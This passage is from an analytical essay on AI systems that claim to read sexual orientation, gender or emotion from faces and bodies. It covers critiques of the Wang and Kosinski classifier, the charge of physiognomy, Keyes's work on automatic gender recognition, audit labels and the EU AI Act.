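Even if better photographs did reveal an anatomical difference, it would be a difference between averages. Kosinski and Wang themselves say they know "many very masculine gay men and very feminine gay women". Height also differs on average. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, 10 percent of the lesbians were taller than 5 feet 9 inches, compared with 5 percent of the straight women. This difference is real, but guessing that the taller of two women is the lesbian works only 51 percent of the time, and nobody would conclude that lesbians are essentially tall.

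These three critics expect scientists to eventually find reliable physiological correlates of orientation, and they object only to this evidence. Other critics object to the categories. Within weeks of the first news reports, The Disorder of Things' *The Face of Sexuality* (2017) argued that "the homosexual" and "the heterosexual" are historical inventions, and that the Stanford researchers took them for natural facts and made them seem more natural.

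Keyes, Hitzig and Blell's objection belongs with this second kind of criticism. Judging from their abstract, they would probably say that the researchers took users' own statements about whom they wanted to meet and, as with the phallometric test, turned them into a measurement of the body. In a note, they add that the face classifier paper had been cited 305 times in less than two years, and that the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and two other large newspapers had reported on it. These figures make it plausible that the idea reached a large public with the authority of science behind it, although many of the citations may be critical and people who read about the idea may not have believed it.

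### The return of physiognomy

Many critics call the study physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character or inner traits from the face or body. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI*, for example, places the study in that tradition, along with a classifier that two computer scientists built to tell criminals from other people. Keyes, Hitzig and Blell do not use the word in their abstract or notes. Their concern overlaps with this criticism but is wider, since it also covers genes, which physiognomists did not study.

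Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case that physiognomy has returned. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank such things as a person's character, capabilities, legally protected status or future from physical or behavioural characteristics. Where nineteenth-century investigators measured heads with calipers to draw conclusions about people's minds, developers now use software to measure faces, gaits and voices, and sell conclusions about who will commit a crime or make a good employee. Stark and Hutson argue that this kind of inference is intrinsic to computer vision when it is applied to people, so engineers can revive physiognomy without meaning to. They want lawmakers to treat such systems as inherently unfair and deceptive, and they see little use in making them fairer or more transparent.

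Their historical comparison is strong, but they overstate how badly the technology works. They cite Wang and Kosinski's paper among their examples and describe such systems as no better at prediction than random number generators. That may be true of some products that claim to spot a good employee, but the orientation classifier beats chance on several sets of photographs. Their definition is also very broad. It includes inferring body composition from physical characteristics, which would seem to cover a hospital program that estimates a patient's body fat from a scan.

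Kosinski and Wang reply that physiognomy was based on superstition and racist theories, but that its main claim, that character is "to some extent, displayed on one's face", has turned out to be right. Kosinski answered differently in an interview with Simmons (2021) for Stanford's business school, after publishing a similar study of political views. He said that "we're not really talking about faces here" but about images, which also reflect self-presentation, image quality and head position. If the same is true of the pictures of gay men and lesbians, the charge of physiognomy is much weaker, because inferring something from a person's eyeshadow is different from inferring their character from their bone structure. In that case, however, the hormonal explanation also loses its main support.

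### A warning or a blueprint

Kosinski and Wang say they published the study to warn people. Companies and governments already used facial recognition, start-ups had filed patents for reading intimate traits from faces, and in some countries being exposed as gay can lead to a death sentence. They used only free tools and standard methods, so in their view they gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Kosinski told Simmons that they were reluctant to publish, first shared the results with policymakers and groups that defend gay people, and waited two or three years. He had some reason to think warnings work, because by the pair's account Facebook stopped showing users' "likes" to the public within weeks of his 2013 paper on what they reveal.

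Keyes, Hitzig and Blell reject this defence in a scathing note. They ask why a warning required Wang and Kosinski to explain in detail how to build a "gay face" detector, and say we should be grateful that the pair did not campaign for disarmament by detonating a hydrogen bomb and publishing the plans. They also write that the pair "later claimed" this motive, which is unfair because the original paper, as quoted by Leuner, mentions an "urgent need" to make policymakers and gay communities aware of the risk. The comparison with a bomb is also weak, since anyone with a laptop could already have combined the same free tools.

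A better objection to the defence is that a warning about privacy needs only the claim that photographs carry a signal. As Kosinski and Wang themselves point out, it makes no difference to a man in danger whether his jaw or his camera angle reveals that he is gay. Their discussion of hormones therefore added nothing to the warning, and it is the part of their paper most likely to encourage the belief that gay people are a different kind of human being. Dawei Wang gave much the same warning without discussing hormones. He showed that people cannot protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting them.

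### Faces that belong to nobody

Newer AI models can do the reverse and turn a label into a face. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which handle both text and images. They asked a Google model and an OpenAI model to alter 1,002 faces generated by other AI programs, making each one look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white and also gay or straight. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or other people, because in a pilot the models had used rainbow pins and romantic partners to signal orientation.

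The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were 83 to 88 percent accurate on balanced sets, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. As a check, the researchers split the pictures made under a single label into two halves and tried to tell the halves apart. Accuracy fell to 50 to 53 percent, so the label had caused the difference. The classifiers relied mainly on skin and hair, and hair mattered much more in female-looking faces than in male-looking ones.

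The researchers gave the altered pictures back to the models without the labels and asked for character sketches. Sketches of the faces made to look gay more often described people who worked in fashion or theatre, while soccer came up more often in sketches of the faces made to look straight.

The 88 percent measures something different from the figures for the dating photographs. Wang and Kosinski's labels described real people, so their program could have learned something about those people. The faces in this study belong to no real person, so they have no sexual orientation to detect. Each "gay" picture began as the same face as a "straight" one, so the differences could come only from what the models had learned to associate with the two words. A classifier that separates the pictures has therefore detected a stereotype. The study covers only two models and artificial faces, and Datta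 and colleagues do not present it as direct evidence of harm to anyone.

They also asked the models whether a person in a picture was gay or straight. Both consistently refused, usually on the grounds that nobody can determine sexual orientation from appearance. But the Google model refused almost no requests to make a face look gay or straight, and the OpenAI model refused 17 to 30 percent, depending on the set of faces.

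## How does the argument connect to the critique of automatic gender recognition?

Before the 2021 article, Keyes had criticized automatic gender recognition (AGR), which also looks for an identity in the body. AGR software assigns a gender to a person from a face, voice, body or other data. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti's *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), companies use it in advertising, security and healthcare, and commercial face-analysis services offer it as a standard feature. Some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day, as VentureBeat recounts in *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

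To build such a system, developers collect photographs of faces, and people label each one "male" or "female". The software finds the face in each picture, crops out the neck and background, and evens out the size and lighting. It then turns the face into numbers, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, and a classifier learns which numbers tend to go with which label. The classifier assigns one of the two labels to each new face, even if the person is neither a man nor a woman. Vendors rarely document whether the labels refer to sex or gender identity.

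For most people the two match, so the software usually gets the answer right. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photographs grouped by hashtags such as #woman and #transman. On average, the services gave the matching label to 98.3 percent of women, 97.6 percent of men, 87.3 percent of trans women and 70.5 percent of trans men. The services had no label for non-binary people, so they could not classify any of them correctly.

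### "The Misgendering Machines"

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) asked how the researchers who develop AGR understand gender. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition and found 58 relevant papers, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 28 were about AGR itself, and 30 used gender as a test problem for a more general method.

Keyes, who is trans, read each paper for explicit or implied signs of three assumptions: that gender is binary (there are only two), immutable (nobody can change theirs) and physiological (the outwardly visible body determines it). Fifty-five papers (94.8 percent) treated gender as binary, 42 (72.4 percent) as immutable and 35 (60.3 percent) as physiological. Among the papers on AGR, 82.1 percent treated it as physiological. Papers that did not make one of these assumptions mostly did not disagree with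 it either. Many never discussed the matter, and some tied gender to other parts of a person's appearance, such as lipstick.

The figure for binary gender is the most reliable, since a dataset with two labels is easy to recognize. Immutability required more interpretation. One team, puzzled by a face tagged as female, wrote that "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counts this as a sign that the team treated gender as immutable, because it did not consider that the person might be trans. Keyes did the coding alone, and another reader might have counted differently.

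Keyes also examined 12 human-computer interaction papers that used AGR as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or any limitation in the software's model of gender. One team did check the software against Twitter profiles. Its labels matched the profiles of 82 percent of users who described themselves with words like "wife" or "mom", and 86 percent of those who used words like "husband" or "dad".

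Engineers proposed using AGR to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Keyes points out that the operator might then demand identification, turn a trans woman away or call the police, who already mistreat many trans people. An architect who installs gendered doors also has less reason to include a bathroom for everyone. Other engineers proposed billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women, so a trans man might see one switch to dresses as he approached.

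Most commercial uses were still prototypes in 2018, so these were predictions of harm from proposed systems. If 1,000 women used a bathroom in a day, even software at the door that classified 98.3 percent of them correctly would raise 17 false alarms, many about women who are not trans.

### Why better data does not answer the objection

Developers can reduce error rates. *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial AGR, found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The audited companies then released more accurate versions. Buolamwini recommended that developers use more diverse datasets.

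Keyes rejects this remedy in *Counting the Countless* (Real Life, 2019), which describes data science as "the inhumane reduction of humanity down to what can be counted". A survey may let people describe their gender in their own words, but an analyst who wants to compare the answers must decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, which loses some of what people said. Keyes also argues that the owners of data systems respond to failure by collecting more data. For example, a health insurer that tracks food purchases might miss the corner shop where Keyes buys groceries and conclude that Keyes lives on one meal of fried chicken a month. If Keyes complained, the insurer would put a sensor in the shop. Similarly, more photographs of Black people would make facial recognition work better for the police who already target them.

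The essay goes too far in treating this reduction as harmful in itself. Buolamwini and Gebru also had to sort people into groups to discover the unequal errors. Accuracy also matters to people under surveillance, because a false match can lead the police to the wrong person.

The essay helps explain Bruder's reading of the 2021 article. In the essay, Keyes discusses "administrative violence" and credits the phrase to Dean Spade, who writes on trans issues and the law. The 2021 article cites the essay, so Bruder had a better basis for using the phrase than Hoffmann's absence from the reference list suggests.

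*The Misgendering Machines* contains a more precise argument against relying on better data. Even if developers added many trans people and a "non-binary" label to the training data, until error rates were equal for every group, the software would still assign people a gender from the outside. Keyes thinks people's own knowledge of their gender should come first, and therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for "non-consensually defining someone's gender" a contradiction in terms.

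That claim is too strong if the software only guesses. People guess one another's gender all day, and a trans woman may be glad when a stranger gets hers right. The guess becomes a definition when someone acts on it and she cannot correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti therefore propose that the software show its guess to the user, who has five seconds to correct it and whose answer is final. They would also ban the use of AGR to decide who gets a service or a benefit, which would rule out the Berlin discount. They acknowledge the objection that a company that lets users correct the guess could simply ask them their gender instead.

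A dispute over Giggle, a women-only app that used AGR to screen its users, shows that removing the software would not be enough. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the software classified Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, as a woman. Some months later, a person reviewed her picture, decided she was a man and blocked her, and Tickle sued. The software's classification was more accurate than the reviewer's, but Giggle did not treat her own word as decisive in either check.

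### Assigning a category and explaining it

In both the 2018 and the 2021 article, Keyes objects to the idea that an identity can be read from the body. But developers of AGR take the categories "man" and "woman" for granted and sell a tool that assigns people to them, whereas the scientists in the later article hope to explain what makes people autistic or gay. The harm therefore comes about differently. AGR can get a woman thrown out of a bathroom even if nobody believes that it reveals her essence. Zhou's genetic study assigned no child to a category, so any harm of the kind Keyes and colleagues describe would have to come from what people believe about the findings. An idea about autism is also harder to withdraw than a gender classifier, which a building manager can switch off.

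The remedies also differ. In 2018 Keyes advised researchers to rely on people's self-reported gender. But Wang and Kosinski's labels were also self-reported, and Keyes, Hitzig and Blell still criticize their study. Asking people keeps a researcher from mislabelling them, but the researcher can still treat the identity they report as a physical trait, such as the shape of their jaws.

Keyes's principle that self-knowledge comes first is also harder to apply to autism, because a small child cannot say that he is autistic the way an adult can say that she is a woman or who she is attracted to.

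### Auto-essentialization

*Auto-essentialization* (Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, 2021) makes a parallel argument about gender and race. Its title refers to automated technology that revives the ideas of essential difference that European powers established under colonial rule. In India, for example, British officials tried to bring about the gradual "extinction" of the hijras, whom they regarded as sexually deviant. The sexologist Havelock Ellis compared women's pelvises and claimed that the broader hips of white women marked the highest races. In Rwanda, Belgian scientists measured skulls and ranked the Tutsi above the Hutu. The colonial government later printed people's ethnicity on identity cards, which killers relied on in the 1994 genocide.

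According to Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna, earlier investigators had mostly looked for race in the face and for sex in other parts of the body, such as the pelvis, genitals and chromosomes. Automatic gender recognition combines the two traditions by looking for sex in the face. "Truth from the Machine" has some connection to this history, since it cites María Lugones's work on the coloniality of gender.

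One way to read *Gender Shades* is that the companies needed more pictures of women of colour. The history above suggests another reading, that developers had made white faces the standard for what a woman looks like, much as Ellis did with hips. In a spoken-word piece, Buolamwini shows Amazon's software labelling Ida B. Wells, the Black journalist who documented lynchings, as male with 92.9 percent certainty. More pictures might correct that label, but the developers would still be trying to tell who is a woman from the structure of a face.

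The historical argument gives reason to suspect the categories, but it cannot show that the software fails. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna also rely on a 1992 program that used measurements such as eyebrow thickness and nose width. It classified 87.5 percent of new faces correctly, and they infer from its errors that facial features do not map onto a male/female binary. The errors may show only that the program was crude, since later services correctly classified 98 percent of women. That higher accuracy does not prove that a face contains an essence of womanhood either, because hairstyle and makeup may account for part of it.

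### Labels for auditors

The best argument for keeping gender labels comes from people who audit systems for unequal treatment. Buolamwini and Gebru needed such labels, and so does anyone checking whether a hiring program ranks women lower. If nobody records gender, that bias may go unnoticed. Keyes accepts part of this argument, since *The Misgendering Machines* ends by calling for an audit of automatic gender recognition on pictures of trans people of different races.

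Self-reported labels are best for auditing how a system treats people of a given identity. But many existing datasets lack them, and people may not want to supply them if disclosing their gender would put them in danger. People can also use a dataset against those in it. The computer scientist Karl Ricanek compiled videos that trans people had posted on YouTube about their hormone treatment, mostly without their consent. He wanted to know whether a terrorist could use hormones to get past face recognition at a border.

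A label of perceived gender records only how someone looks to an observer. It suits studies of discrimination, because a shop guard who follows women around acts on how they look, not how they identify. It is also the only gender label available for pictures of people who do not exist. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used an AI model to label people in millions of generated images as female, male or unclear. When "nonbinary" was added as an option, the model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. The extra category therefore did little to make the audit more inclusive, and the few figures given that label can show only what the model associates with the word.

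An analyst can use labels for perceived gender without believing that a face reveals a person's gender, although shortening "perceived gender" to "gender" in a table encourages that belief. Keyes concludes that designers should simply avoid AGR. This is convincing for bathroom doors and billboards, but less so for an audit that reports only group totals and never uses a label to decide how someone is treated. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna allow for such an exception, suggesting that tightly limited uses outside the control of companies and militaries might serve equity.

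### What Keyes would build

In 2019 Keyes called for a "radical data science" that would give people control over their own data, but was still working out how to achieve it. Keyes and Creel (2022) offer some proposals in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, after first explaining why adding marginalized people to the data is not enough. The company building the system still decides what it is for, and people may have good reasons to stay out of it. IBM, for instance, responded to complaints about bias with a dataset called Diversity in Faces, which Keyes and Creel see as a way of drawing more people into surveillance.

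Their main proposal is multitask federated learning. In federated learning, the raw data stays on each person's phone, whereas ordinarily a company would gather it all in one place to train a single model. The company receives only what the model has learned on each phone or a reduced, anonymized version of the data. "Multitask" means that participants can choose what the model should learn, so a group could pursue a question that doesn't interest the company.

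They also suggest running several models trained on different data or categories and letting users see where the results differ. Finally, they want people to take part in automated decisions, because those who see a system fail learn when to distrust it. They cite the 2021 article on this point and add that people are less likely to challenge an algorithm's decision than a human one. This reluctance would help explain how AI could lend legitimacy to a disputed idea.

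Keyes and Creel admit that federated learning does nothing about how data is produced or whose knowledge society values. It would not fix automatic gender recognition, since a classifier trained on people's own phones could still assign them a gender. Showing the results of several models might help more, because if two classifiers disagreed about a woman's face, a guard would at least have a reason to ask her.

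### Emotion recognition and European law

Keyes later turned to software that is said to read emotions from faces. In *The Infopolitics of feeling*, McInerney and Keyes (2024) argue that this software treats culturally approved expressions as the human norm. They base this on a close reading of the autobiography of Rana el Kaliouby, who founded the emotion-recognition company Affectiva. They argue that the book presents el Kaliouby as the ideal, expressive person, in contrast to two stereotypes whom the software must "cure": the unfeeling autistic person and the "inscrutable Oriental". The idea of a cure recalls the attempts to "find, and fix" identities in the 2021 article. An autobiography is good evidence of how a founder presents a product, but not of what the product measures. McInerney nevertheless concludes that emotion recognition has no place in society, according to the *Hot Take*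 episode of the podcast The Good Robot.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would cover a commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's classifier. It would not cover AGR or a face test for autism, because the list does not include gender or disability. Those may still count as high-risk systems, which companies can sell if they meet the Act's requirements.

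The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which should still allow auditing. It also exempts categorizing biometric data in law enforcement, where Keyes fears some of the worst harm. A separate rule bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and the medical exception might cover software sold as a treatment for autistic people.
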